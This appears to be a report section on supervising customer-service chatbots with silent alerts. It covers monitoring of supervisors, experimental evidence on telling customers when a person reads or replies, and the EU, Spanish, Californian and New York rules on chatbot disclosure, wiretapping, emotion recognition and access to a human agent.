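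A more serious objection is that constant measurement adds surveillance to an industry that already has a lot of it. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020), a report for an American union, describes call centres as known for heavy electronic monitoring, which earlier research has linked to stress and burnout. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work* describes contact centre software that rates workers' friendliness and empathy from their voices, and warns that managing "quality" can turn into controlling behaviour. Some vendors also record the keystrokes of people who work from home.

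Keystroke counts would be a particularly bad way to judge reviewers. In the programming study, people went without typing for 62 per cent of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, and 43 per cent on tasks where they didn't. Those who fixed it may have been reading or thinking during that time, which a keystroke count would have recorded as idle.

Fear of punishment can also damage the review. The DeGroote School of Business cites survey evidence that customers get better service when workers can use their own judgement and don't fear punishment. Frightened staff are also less likely to tell managers what is wrong with new technology. A supervisor who expects a reprimand for each missed test has reason to take over every doubtful chat and to keep quiet about a useless trigger.

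Unions have negotiated limits on monitoring. OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) mentions an agreement on surveillance between the call centre company Teleperformance and a union federation. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) says it is still unclear whether such terms change the working day.

As a compromise, the company could tell supervisors that tests exist, show each of them her own results and report only team figures to managers, since only the team figures are precise anyway. Managers should still see extreme individual results, because complete anonymity would protect a supervisor who dismisses everything unread. A supervisor who catches 5 of 27 faults is almost certainly doing worse than one who catches 19. The lower scorer's manager should first check whether she has been working the busiest shift, and whether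 she saw the faults but had no permission to fix them.

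## Should customers know that a person is reading or replying?

A company can warn customers at the start of a chat that someone may read their messages, tell them when a person joins, or say nothing. The best evidence on these choices comes from *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023), which reports a field experiment and an online experiment.

### Four versions of one chat

The field experiment ran for two weeks in February 2019 on the website of a multinational telecommunications company. The chatbot introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot", but service agents wrote or approved some of Lisa's replies, and the company had never told customers this. The software estimated what each message was about, such as cancelling a contract. When its confidence was above 95 per cent, it sent a fixed reply. Otherwise it passed the message to a service agent, who could approve,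 edit or replace the software's suggested reply. Service agents stepped in during 60.8 per cent of the chats.

The software randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four versions of the chat. One had a notice at the start, one had a notice whenever a service agent stepped in, one had both and one had neither. The start notice, an extra sentence in the welcome message, said that if the chatbot, Lisa, didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer".

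Whether the step-in was announced or hidden, the chatbot, Lisa, first asked the customer to wait. When it was announced, Lisa then said it didn't know the answer and wrote, "I will pass it on to my human colleague". When it was hidden, Lisa wrote, "Currently looking for an answer to your question", while a service agent looked for the answer. The service agents had the same training and the same stock replies in all four versions.

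| Average per chat | No notice | Start only | Step-in only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in each customer message | 7.1 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Replies from a service agent | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Service agents' total response time | 38 s | 53 s | 54 s | 63 s |

The researchers measured style by combining message length, complexity and the share of function words, such as pronouns and prepositions. A high score means the customer wrote in full sentences, as people write to each other. The researchers measured workload by combining the number of replies, the response time and how much service agents had to write themselves. In their statistical model, the start notice had an effect of 0.143 on style and the step-in notice 0.066, while style had an effect of 0.380 on workload.

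These coefficients are standardised, so each gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the cause rises by one standard deviation. About half the customers got each notice, so the standard deviation of a notice is 0.5, and going from no notice to a notice is a change of two standard deviations. The start notice therefore moved style by 2 × 0.143, or 0.29 standard deviations, and the step-in notice moved it by 0.13.

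Multiplying by 0.380 gives the effect on workload that passes through style, which is small for both notices, at 0.11 standard deviations for the start notice and 0.05 for the step-in notice. For the start notice, that is roughly one extra reply from a service agent in every eight to ten chats. Even this estimate may be too high, because the researchers assigned the notices at random but not the style. A customer with a complicated problem writes longer messages and is more likely to need a person anyway.

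The table shows a much larger increase in work, of nearly three extra replies per ten chats with either notice alone. Style therefore explains less than half of the start notice's effect, and even less of the step-in notice's, because that notice hardly lengthened customers' messages. The model assumes that notices affect workload only through style, so it can't explain the rest. Customers who saw the start notice asked for a person more often, but only 3.3 per cent of all chats contained such a request. Chats with either notice also lasted about a minute longer. Perhaps customers asked more questions when they knew that a person had joined.

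Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that the notices raised the cost of human help by 38 to 70 per cent, which matches the rise in replies. The notices did not measurably change how well the chats solved customers' problems. Customers who saw the start notice wrote slightly more negative messages.

### Wanting to make a good impression

The researchers ran the online experiment to find out why customers changed their style. They asked 288 people to query an unexpectedly high bill, supposedly to test a telecommunications company's new service. The participants saw the same notices as customers in the field, but no service agent took part. The chatbot wrote every message and paused once for 50 seconds to give the impression that a person was answering.

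People who saw no notice wrote 7.1 words per message, compared with 9.0 for those who saw the start notice, 10.6 for those who saw the step-in notice, and 12.3 for those who saw both. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had cared about making a good impression. The average was 2.7 without a notice and between 3.5 and 3.7 with one.

A wish to make a good impression seems to explain about a third of each notice's effect on style. The paper treats the start notice's effect as fully explained because the remainder was not statistically significant, but that remainder was larger than the explained part. Participants also answered the questions after the chat, so having written politely may have influenced their answers.

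Most participants said they would want to know if a person was involved. Some said they would feel fooled and trust the company less if they later found out that it had kept this from them.

### Does the result still hold?

The 2019 chatbot handled full sentences badly because long messages were harder to match to a fixed request with 95 per cent confidence. Chatbots built on large language models handle full sentences well. Gnewuch and colleagues expected that the effect of message style on workload might fade as the technology improved.

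Customers still write more politely and grammatically to human agents than to chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human service agents with messages they sent to chatbots built on language models. The messages to human agents scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness and 5.3 per cent higher for grammar, but were no more informative, clear or emotional. Customers weren't randomly assigned to a person or a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from differences between the customers who use each.

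The second step, from writing style to workload, looks much weaker now. Zhang and Yu trained a small language model on messages written to people, so that it could recognise what customers wanted, and tested it on messages written to chatbots. Adding terse and elaborate rewrites to the training data improved accuracy by only 2.9 per cent. Polishing the terse messages before the model processed them lowered accuracy by 1.9 per cent. Larger models probably depend even less on style. Gnewuch and colleagues suggested limiting the length of customers' messages, which made sense for Lisa but would now lose useful detail.

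The rest of the extra work could remain, because better language software doesn't stop customers from asking a person more questions. A start notice could also make customers slightly more negative, which would lead a monitor with a sensitive sentiment rule to raise more alerts.

Nobody appears to have repeated the field experiment with a modern chatbot, but a company could easily do so. With about 1,600 chats in each of two groups, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in workload of a tenth of a standard deviation. The company with 10,000 conversations a day could collect that many in less than half a day.

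Newer studies deal mostly with what customers think of human involvement. *The Future of Work* (Le, Sajtos and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 people. When participants could see a person and a chatbot working together, they thought the two made a better team and the service ran more smoothly, which made them more satisfied. According to Blaurock et al., the signals of this teamwork included announcing a transfer and showing whether the person or the software was supervising. In a later article for practitioners, Le, Sajtos and Kunz recommend announcing each handover and sending the customer a summary at the end.

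Knowing that a person is involved can also make customers trust advice more, even when the advice is no better. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 130 customers of a German savings bank received advice on whether to invest in ten loans. They followed the advice more often when it came from a banker who had worked with AI than when it came from AI alone, although both were right about seven of the ten loans. Removing any mention of AI from the banker's advice made no significant difference. A follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but did not make them think it was better.

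A label alone may achieve little. In *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), people read identical investment reports with different labels, and the one labelled as human-supervised AI had the lowest credibility, though the differences were small. Readers cared most about whether someone competent had reviewed the report. If a shop advertises "human supervision" but its supervisors read only one conversation in seven, customers may ignore the claim, or they may believe it and trust a refund message that nobody has checked.

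### The case for silence

Announcing every alert would interrupt many customers unnecessarily. At the company with 1,350 alerts a day, 950 are false, and supervisors should leave most of those conversations alone. A customer who is happily choosing a desk doesn't need to hear that someone is looking into her case. The company can avoid these interruptions by telling customers about a person only when that person writes to them.

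A notice can also lead customers to expect help that never comes. If the chatbot writes that a colleague is on the way when all ten supervisors are busy, the customer waits because of a false statement. Sending the notice only after a supervisor has accepted the alert prevents this. Until then, the chatbot can truthfully write that it has asked for help and that the wait time is unknown.

Customers might also learn how to set off alerts. In *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, Yifan Yu and colleagues model a company that uses software to detect upset customers and gives them more, which gives customers a reason to exaggerate. According to Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*, the model implies that a less accurate detector can sometimes work better, because exaggeration succeeds less reliably. The model is theoretical, but the same incentive would exist in a shop where customers get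 faster refunds by typing in capitals.

This is a good reason to keep the triggers private, but a company can tell customers that a person is present without revealing what alerted her. Hiding her doesn't keep the triggers secret for long either, since customers can notice that typing in capitals gets results. *Chatbots in Disguise* even found strategic behaviour only among people who hadn't been told that they were dealing with a chatbot. They wrote more negatively than they said they felt and were the least satisfied. That experiment concerned the chatbot's identity, so it is only indirect evidence about a hidden supervisor.

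The risk of embarrassment is a stronger argument for not telling customers that a person is reading. Gnewuch and colleagues cite interviews in which people liked asking a chatbot naive questions because they didn't feel judged. A customer who can't follow a simple bill, or can't pay it, may give up if she thinks a stranger is reading. But not telling her avoids this only by leaving her mistaken about who is reading, and she may be far more embarrassed if she finds out. A company that wants to offer privacy could keep staff out of some conversations unless the customer agrees, and tell customers about this policy.

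### The case for telling

The same candour is a reason to tell customers that a person may be reading. CXM's *Customers Confess to AI What They Would Never Tell Your Team*, a trade article, attributes it partly to the feeling that talking to software is anonymous. A customer may mention her debts or an illness because she thinks only a machine will process the message. If she doesn't know that a supervisor can read it, she can't decide what to share with that person.

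One argument against telling customers is that a notice may stop a customer from mentioning the thing that would get her help. This is a real drawback, though its size is uncertain. PsyPost reports a study in which people revealed slightly more to a chatbot introduced as human, so believing they are talking to a person doesn't always make people hold back. Another argument, that companies store transcripts anyway, is weak because a person reading along is very different from a stored transcript that nobody opens.

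A person who secretly replies as the chatbot also deceives customers. *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* starts from the principle that users have a right to know who or what they are dealing with. Companies usually apply this to software that passes for a person, but it applies just as well to a person who writes as "Lisa, an automated chatbot." Supervisors who silently take over a chat hide their part in it. Yang and colleagues considered a version of their experiment that hid the banker's part in the advice in the same way, but rejected it as ethically risky.

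The best defence of a hidden reply is that the customer loses nothing. She gets the same refund whoever types the message, and in the 2019 experiment hidden help solved problems just as well. This is fairly convincing when an agent sends a stock reply about opening hours, but less so when the customer is upset. In *When customers know it's AI*, people judged identical replies to food delivery complaints, and in emotional cases they found sympathy from AI inauthentic. A supervisor who writes a heartfelt apology under the chatbot's name will probably get the same reaction.

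Customers can't reliably tell whether a person or a chatbot is writing to them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), everyone who got advice from a language model recognised it as one, but only 64 per cent of those advised by a person believed their adviser was a person.

Finally, someone in trouble may want to know that help is coming. The lamp customer might have stopped arguing with the chatbot, and someone about to send money to a scammer might wait. But if no one comes, the broken promise does more harm than it would in an ordinary complaint. That is a reason to have someone available before promising help, and to give the customer something useful to do in the meantime.

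### Forms of notice

Companies can choose options between telling customers nothing and announcing everything. The table compares three of them, along with truthful answers to customers who ask.

| Form | What the customer learns | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| General notice at the start | A person may read or reply | Whether anyone does, and when |
| Notice when a person writes | Who wrote the message | Reading, and private advice to the chatbot |
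| Request button beside hidden alerts | How to get a person | Both reading and replying |
| Truthful answer on request | The answer to her question | Anything she doesn't ask about |

A general notice is easy to provide and is the only one of the four that covers a person reading the chat from the start, but it leaves customers unsure whether a person is involved. In a separate check, Gnewuch and colleagues showed 120 people videos of the four versions and asked them to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a person had been involved. The average was 1.5 without a notice, 3.8 with the start notice and 6.2 with the step-in notice.

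Customers may also forget a notice shown at the start of a chat. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98 per cent of people remembered a label identifying the chatbot as AI, but only 79 per cent remembered a notice that it was trying to persuade them. Of those who saw no label, 30 per cent wrongly remembered seeing one. A company therefore can't test its notice just by asking customers whether they saw it.

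A notice shown when a person writes is much clearer than the general notice, but it comes too late for a customer who wouldn't have mentioned her illness had she known a person could read the chat. It also doesn't cover advice that a supervisor gives the chatbot privately. If the supervisor dictates a sentence and the chatbot relays it word for word, the chatbot should attribute the sentence to a colleague. If the supervisor only answers a question about policy, the general notice is probably enough.

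A button for requesting a human agent gives customers control and less reason to fake anger to reach one. It works best if it is available from the start of the chat. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Dootson in which customers became more aggressive when they learned only after a chatbot had failed that they could talk to an employee. But a button can't replace hidden alerts, because a customer who believes a chatbot's false message about a refund has no reason to press it.

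*Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that a chatbot should always answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human. With silent alerts, a customer might also ask, "Is anyone reading this?" The chatbot can say yes or no only if the software reports whether a supervisor has the conversation open. Otherwise, it should say that someone may be reading.

A reasonable default combines a short notice at the start, a visible button, hidden alerts, and a supervisor who introduces herself before she writes. The customer knows that people may read her messages and who is writing to her. The triggers stay private, and a false alert doesn't interrupt her.

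### A billing error, a fraud and a threat of suicide

Suppose a phone company has charged a customer twice and the chatbot keeps explaining the tariff. A supervisor can read the conversation without another notice because the one at the start covers it. If she approves a credit in private, the chatbot can tell the customer that a colleague approved it, which also helps if the credit doesn't arrive. If she takes over, she should give her name and mention the double charge so that the customer doesn't mistake her for another automated reply. She should do this even if it makes the chat a minute longer.

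Suspected fraud calls for more secrecy, but only about the suspicion itself. *RealityTest* (2026), which tests whether chatbots admit to being AI, includes a bank customer who asks about a charge she doesn't recognise. Such a customer has good reason to distrust a stranger who joins the chat, so the bank should say when a person joins and let her confirm that they work there, for example by calling the number on her card.

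If a scammer is dictating the customer's replies or watching her screen, a message that the fraud team has joined would warn the scammer too. The supervisor should first hold the payment, which protects the customer even if the scammer keeps her on the phone, and then try to reach her another way. If the bank suspects the customer herself, the supervisor can introduce herself and ask the usual identity questions without explaining why the software alerted her. She doesn't have to pose as a chatbot to keep that confidential, and the notice at the start of the chat is still true.

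If a customer mentions suicide while asking about a bill, the chatbot should respond to that at once, even if no supervisor is free. It should stop talking about the bill and show the local emergency number and a crisis line. It should send the alert at the same time, without waiting for the customer to press a button, because she may not be able to ask for help. The chatbot should tell her that it has called for a person, but it should not promise that someone is joining until a trained person has accepted the alert.

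A customer in crisis should have a say in who helps her. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to either a person or AI, and its title gives the main result. The study did not test a crisis protocol, but its result is a reason to offer her a phone call, a chat with a person, or both, instead of switching her without asking. If she refuses, the emergency number should stay on the screen, a trained person should keep reading, and the chatbot should tell her that someone is reading.

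The alert should go to someone trained to talk with customers who mention suicide. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), an expert suspected that one human volunteer's poor support had come from AI, and a billing specialist using stock replies could easily give the same impression. A notice at the start of the chat could still discourage some customers from mentioning suicide at all. None of these studies measured how many it would discourage, so a company that serves people in debt or in poor health should ask its customers about the notice before settling on the wording.

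## What does the law require?

A sensible default is to have a notice at the start, a visible button and a supervisor who introduces herself, and some places now require parts of this. A company's duties depend on where the customer lives, how big the company is and whether the customer types or speaks. None of the laws below mentions silent alerts by name, so a company has to work out its duties from laws on chatbots, personal data, wiretapping, biometrics and customer service.

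### Telling customers that they face a machine

In the European Union, this duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act of 2024. Providers must design a chatbot so that people know, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A provider is a company that develops a chatbot, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A shop that commissions a chatbot and calls it Lisa is therefore probably a provider itself, and can't leave the notice to its supplier. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

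The chatbot notice under Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act's timetable entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that it left Article 50 largely untouched.

The only part of Article 50 that was delayed is the duty to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, sound and images. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay never covered the chatbot notice. Both duties are now in force.

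In the United States, the states have written most of the rules. California already prohibits companies from using a bot to mislead people into thinking it is human in order to sell them something. That law doesn't cover a chatbot that handles a refund, because the chatbot isn't selling anything. A new law, AB 1609, covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The law passed in September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

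Maine passed a broader rule in 2025, which requires a notice whenever a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is a person. Utah requires an honest answer when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person. A proposed New York City rule would go further, making it a deceptive trade practice for a company not to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human representative, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. The draft covers traditional phone menus as well as chatbots.

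### After a takeover

All these rules deal with software that passes for a person, and none of them requires a company to tell customers when a supervisor is writing under the chatbot's name. In the 2019 telecommunications experiment, service agents wrote some of the messages from "Lisa, an automated chatbot", which alone would not violate Article 50 or AB 1609.

The start notice can still mislead customers if it says "You are not dealing with a human", which becomes false when the supervisor types her first sentence. EU consumer law prohibits misleading statements only if they are likely to change a customer's decision, such as whether to buy or to pursue a claim. This would be hard to show for a customer who gets the same refund either way. A safer notice is "An automated assistant answers here, and our staff may read or reply", which stays true throughout the chat.

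The greater legal risk comes when the supervisor hands the conversation back. Suppose she introduces herself as Maria, restores the desk order and restarts the chatbot. The next message appears in the same window, and the customer reasonably assumes that Maria wrote it. A company could argue that its notice at the start satisfied Article 50, which only requires disclosure by the first interaction. That argument is weaker in California, where the test is whether a reasonable person would be misled. The chatbot should introduce itself again with a one-line message.

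### Telling customers that someone may be reading

A chat about an order is personal data, so in the EU the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. When a company collects the data, it must tell the customer what it will use the data for, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. Monitoring conversations for signs of trouble is one use, and an outside company that supplies the monitor is a recipient. The company also needs a contract that requires the supplier to handle the data only on the company's instructions. The company doesn't have to send a new notice each time a supervisor opens a chat.

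However, a customer can find out later. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to know when and why staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. The furniture shop's customer could therefore ask when and why someone opened her conversation. The shop could answer only if its log recorded those details and not just "acknowledged".

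California has stricter rules for phone calls. Its 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits eavesdropping on a confidential call without the consent of everyone on it. In *Kight v. CashCall* (2011), a state appeals court rejected a company's argument that its supervisors could secretly listen to customers' calls with other employees because a company can't eavesdrop on its own conversations. A judge might treat a chatbot call differently, because the only employee on the line is the one listening. A notice at the start of the call avoids the question, since a caller who has heard it can't reasonably expect that nobody is listening.

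### Why Google's ability to use the data mattered

The most important case about outside suppliers is *Ambriz v. Google*. It concerns Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which answers calls for other companies. It also supports service agents, for instance by sending them the transcript of the caller's conversation with the chatbot, according to National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025). People who had called these companies sued Google under the 1967 Act. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws* lists two wiretapping claims: that Google intentionally tapped the calls, and that it tried to learn their contents in transit.

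A company can't wiretap a call it is a party to, so the case depended on whether Google was a separate listener or just the company's equipment. Some California judges treat a supplier as equipment, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the recordings for its own purposes. Others ask only whether the supplier could use them that way. On 10 February 2025, the federal court in Northern California took the second view and let the case go ahead.

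Google argued that it didn't train its models on the calls without permission from its business customers. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court considered this irrelevant, because the plaintiffs only had to plausibly allege that Google could use the data to improve its models. The evidence was Google's terms of service, which gave it a conditional right to use the data. According to Top Class Actions (2025), the judge reasoned that it would be illogical for Google to reserve a right to do something it wasn't capable of doing.

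One argument for this test is that the Act separately bans listening to a call and using what one has learned from it. If the ban on listening applied only to those who also used the information, the second ban would add almost nothing. Another California judge had made this argument in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023). A more practical argument is that a caller can't see what a supplier later does with a recording. The argument against the test is that almost any supplier that processes calls on its own servers could use them for something, so the test may treat ordinary contractors as eavesdroppers even if they keep every promise.

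At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling didn't find that Google had broken the law. The same judge had dismissed an earlier version of the lawsuit because the Act exempts telephone companies and those acting for them.

### After Ambriz

Courts have since moved in both directions. In August 2025, in *Popa v. Microsoft*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that routine website tracking had caused no actual harm and dismissed the case. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts this ruling with *Ambriz*, but its title seems premature. *Popa* concerned how someone moved around a website, which is much less private than what a customer says on a call about a bill. Three months after *Popa*, another California court adopted the capability test.

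That case, *Valencia v. Invoca*, concerned something very close to a silent alert. According to *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026), the plaintiffs said that Invoca used software to analyse customers' calls to other businesses, spotting phrases and detecting sentiment, without telling the callers. The court ruled that this could count as eavesdropping, relying on allegations that Invoca could use the data for itself and did so.

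Federal wiretapping law has been more favorable to suppliers. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, callers to dental clinics objected to RingCentral, a phone company whose software transcribed the calls and scored their sentiment in real time. In January 2026 a court in Illinois agreed that secret listening is a harm people can sue over, but it dismissed the case because the federal act exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and live analysis was part of the service RingCentral sold. The same monitor could therefore be lawful under the federal act but still lead to a lawsuit in California.

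Some outcomes depend on technical details that no customer could know. A separate section of the California Act covers calls between certain kinds of telephone. In *Guerra v. Papa John's* (June 2026), a judge ruled that this section didn't apply to a call centre whose staff used computers on wired internet connections, because a computer isn't a landline telephone. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for companies that face such lawsuits, presents this argument as a strong defence but advises them not to rely on it.

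Typed chats carry less risk so far. *Gutierrez v. Converse* was about a chat window that Salesforce helped run on the shoe company's website. The federal appeals court ruled for Converse for lack of evidence, and National Law Review's *No Wire, No Violation* reports that its judges had asked at the hearing whether the Act covers internet messages. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case* interprets the ruling as requiring proof that messages were actually intercepted, not just that they could have been.

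*Converse* doesn't contradict *Ambriz*. The dispute in *Ambriz* was over what Google could do with calls its software was already processing, whereas the plaintiff in *Converse* couldn't show that Salesforce had read her messages in transit. A plaintiff might be able to show this about a live monitor, because it has to read each message as it arrives.

These details matter because the California Act allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. If the company with 10,000 conversations a day held them all by phone with Californians, one day of unlawful monitoring would, in theory, expose it to claims of $50 million.

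Lawyers disagree about how much a company has to tell callers. Loeb & Loeb recommend a clear announcement that the call may be monitored or recorded, before any person or supplier joins. Farley and Saladrigas warn that this standard announcement may not be enough if another company's software analyses the call as it happens. A company could easily mention that software in the announcement. It can reduce the risk further by choosing a supplier that has no contractual right to use the conversations and no practical way to do so.

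### Anger in words and anger in a voice

In the EU, the rules for a monitor that detects anger depend on whether it analyses text or voice. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which comes from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. This definition covers a monitor that detects anger in a customer's tone of voice, but not one that detects it in typed words such as "I WANT TO KEEP THE DESK", because those words are not biometric data.

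The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned uses of AI make the same distinction. They exclude inferences from written text from the definition but include inferences from the way a person types. A monitor that used the speed or rhythm of the customer's typing would therefore meet the definition, even in a text chat.

Google's sentiment analysis is a harder case because it scores what a caller says turn by turn. If the software transcribes the call and scores only the words, it is probably outside the definition, because it doesn't infer the caller's mood from their voice. If it also uses pitch or loudness to judge mood, it falls within the definition. According to the Act's introduction, merely detecting a raised voice doesn't count, but using it to infer anger does. A company can't avoid the rule by renaming its anger alert a "volume alert" if supervisors understand it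 to mean that the customer is angry.

Companies may use emotion recognition on customers, but they must tell customers when they do. This duty is also part of Article 50 and has applied since August 2026. Because the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, further duties will apply from December 2027, including risk management and human oversight.

The rule for employees is much stricter. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that such systems are reliable and were concerned about the imbalance of power between employers and staff. Unlike a customer, who can hang up or buy elsewhere, an employee who refuses to be scored may lose her job. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a call centre, which may use voice software to track its customers' anger but not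 its employees'.

This creates a problem for silent alerts on phone lines when a human agent takes over. Until then, the only human voice on the call is the customer's. Once the agent starts talking, a monitor that scores the whole call would analyse her voice too. The company has to separate the two voices and score only the customer's, or stop scoring when the agent joins. The software Cracked Labs describes, which rates workers' friendliness and empathy from their voices, may well be illegal in the EU.

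The legal distinction between monitoring voice and monitoring text doesn't closely match the risk to the customer. A text monitor can misjudge a person's mood as badly as a voice monitor can, and typed messages may reveal more than tone of voice. Data protection law still covers both kinds of monitoring.

### Reaching a person

Spain gives customers one of the clearest rights to a human agent. Its customer service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), allows companies to use AI but requires them to provide service "by a natural person (not automatic or machine-like)" when the customer asks. The law covers companies of any size that provide essential services such as energy, transport and post. It covers other companies if they have at least 250 employees, more than 50 million euros in turnover or more than 43 million euros on their balance sheet. Banks and telecommunications companies mainly follow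 their own sector's rules.

The law took effect on 28 December 2025. Its preamble mentions six months for companies to adapt, but KPMG (2026) gives the period as twelve, until 28 December 2026. Preambles aren't binding in Spain, and the difference won't matter in a few weeks. Even a small furniture shop has some obligations, because Spain's general consumer code, according to the same preamble, already requires companies that offer service by phone or online to guarantee direct personal attention.

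Spain also sets an average limit of three minutes for answering phone calls. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) explains that a call counts as answered when the customer can state her reason for calling and ask for personal attention. As described, the limit covers the wait until she can ask for a person, which may be shorter than the wait until one speaks to her.

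From January, California's AB 1609 requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a service agent within 15 minutes of a request, or to schedule an appointment. The first version of the bill with a deadline allowed only five minutes. The final law applies during regular business hours, which are roughly ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. It excuses delays caused by unforeseen circumstances and exempts services that have a free version with an optional paid upgrade. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

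New York City proposed its rule on 20 October 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration called it the first of its kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*), although California had passed its law three weeks earlier. The proposal differs from California's law. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a rebuttable presumption that a company breaks the rule if its automated system offers no way to reach a person. The expected route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue and gives her an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company can offer an alternative, such as a callback or an email address.

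The draft also covers customers who never ask for a person. Promising help and then repeatedly and unreasonably giving irrelevant or wrong answers would be a deceptive practice. Companies that break the rule would owe restitution to the customers they harmed and would pay fines from $525 to $3,500. The rule was still a proposal in early November.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a federal bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require call centres to disclose their use of AI and, on request, transfer callers to a service agent in the United States.

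### Can a hidden alert satisfy the right to a human?

Suppose the lamp customer writes, "Can I talk to someone?" The monitor raises an alert, and a supervisor opens the conversation within a minute. What she does next determines whether the company has met its legal duty.

A company has not met a requirement to provide a human agent if the agent only watches the chat or tells the chatbot what to write. California defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides "direct" service or support, and a supervisor who gives a chatbot sentences to send is helping indirectly. Spain's wording excludes automatic attention, which the customer is still getting. Approving the chatbot's drafts is closer to personal service, but not in a system like ASAPP's, where a timer can send a draft that nobody has read.

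It is less clear whether a silent takeover complies with both laws. A person is answering, so the company could argue that it does. But the customer asked for a person and, as far as she can tell, got the chatbot again. She may repeat the request, give up or complain to the authorities, and the company would then have to prove from its logs that a person had been answering. Connecting a customer with a person would ordinarily mean that she knows it has happened. In New York, a silent takeover also wouldn't provide the single step or the estimated wait.

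A company may use a hidden alert to arrange an open handoff. When a customer asks for a person, the alert goes to a free service agent, who then introduces herself. The company would have to treat these alerts differently from the rest, though. A supervisor may dismiss an alert about an annoyed traveller who is doing fine with the chatbot, but she can't dismiss a request for a person because she thinks the chatbot is working well enough.

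This affects staffing. In the 2019 experiment, customers asked for a person in 3.3 per cent of chats. At the company with 10,000 conversations a day, the same share would mean 330 handoffs a day, or about 26 hours of work at Altman's rate for neutral customers. A visible button would probably lead to more handoffs.

The company also can't rely on the monitor to detect requests. Even a good monitor will miss some, such as those made indirectly or in another language, but a button would still work in those cases.

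The right to reach a human agent helps only customers who ask for one, so silent alerts are still useful. New York's ban on repeated unhelpful answers comes closest to covering customers who don't ask, and an alert triggered when the chatbot repeats itself would help a company comply with it.

Hidden help from supervisors could distort the figures that New York City wants companies to report. According to Brinsa, companies would have to report each year how many conversations the automated system resolved without a handoff and how many involved customers who returned within three days. A chat that the system resolved only with a supervisor's private advice would still count as resolved without a handoff, just as it can inflate the containment rate. The city could ask companies to report such chats separately.

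### Decisions that need a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a separate right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the customer explicitly consents, but in those cases the customer can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. Refusing a refund for a 40-euro lamp is probably not significant enough to qualify, but rejecting an insurance claim or cutting off someone's electricity could be.

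A silent alert doesn't by itself involve a person in such a decision. If the monitor flags 13.5 per cent of conversations, as in the worked example, the chatbot's decisions in the rest remain fully automated. Even in a flagged conversation, European data protection authorities require more than a token gesture, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A supervisor who confirms every refusal without reading it, or who has no permission to reverse one, wouldn't meet that standard.

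In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself because the lender relied on it so heavily. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's recommendation could count as the decision if supervisors nearly always follow it.

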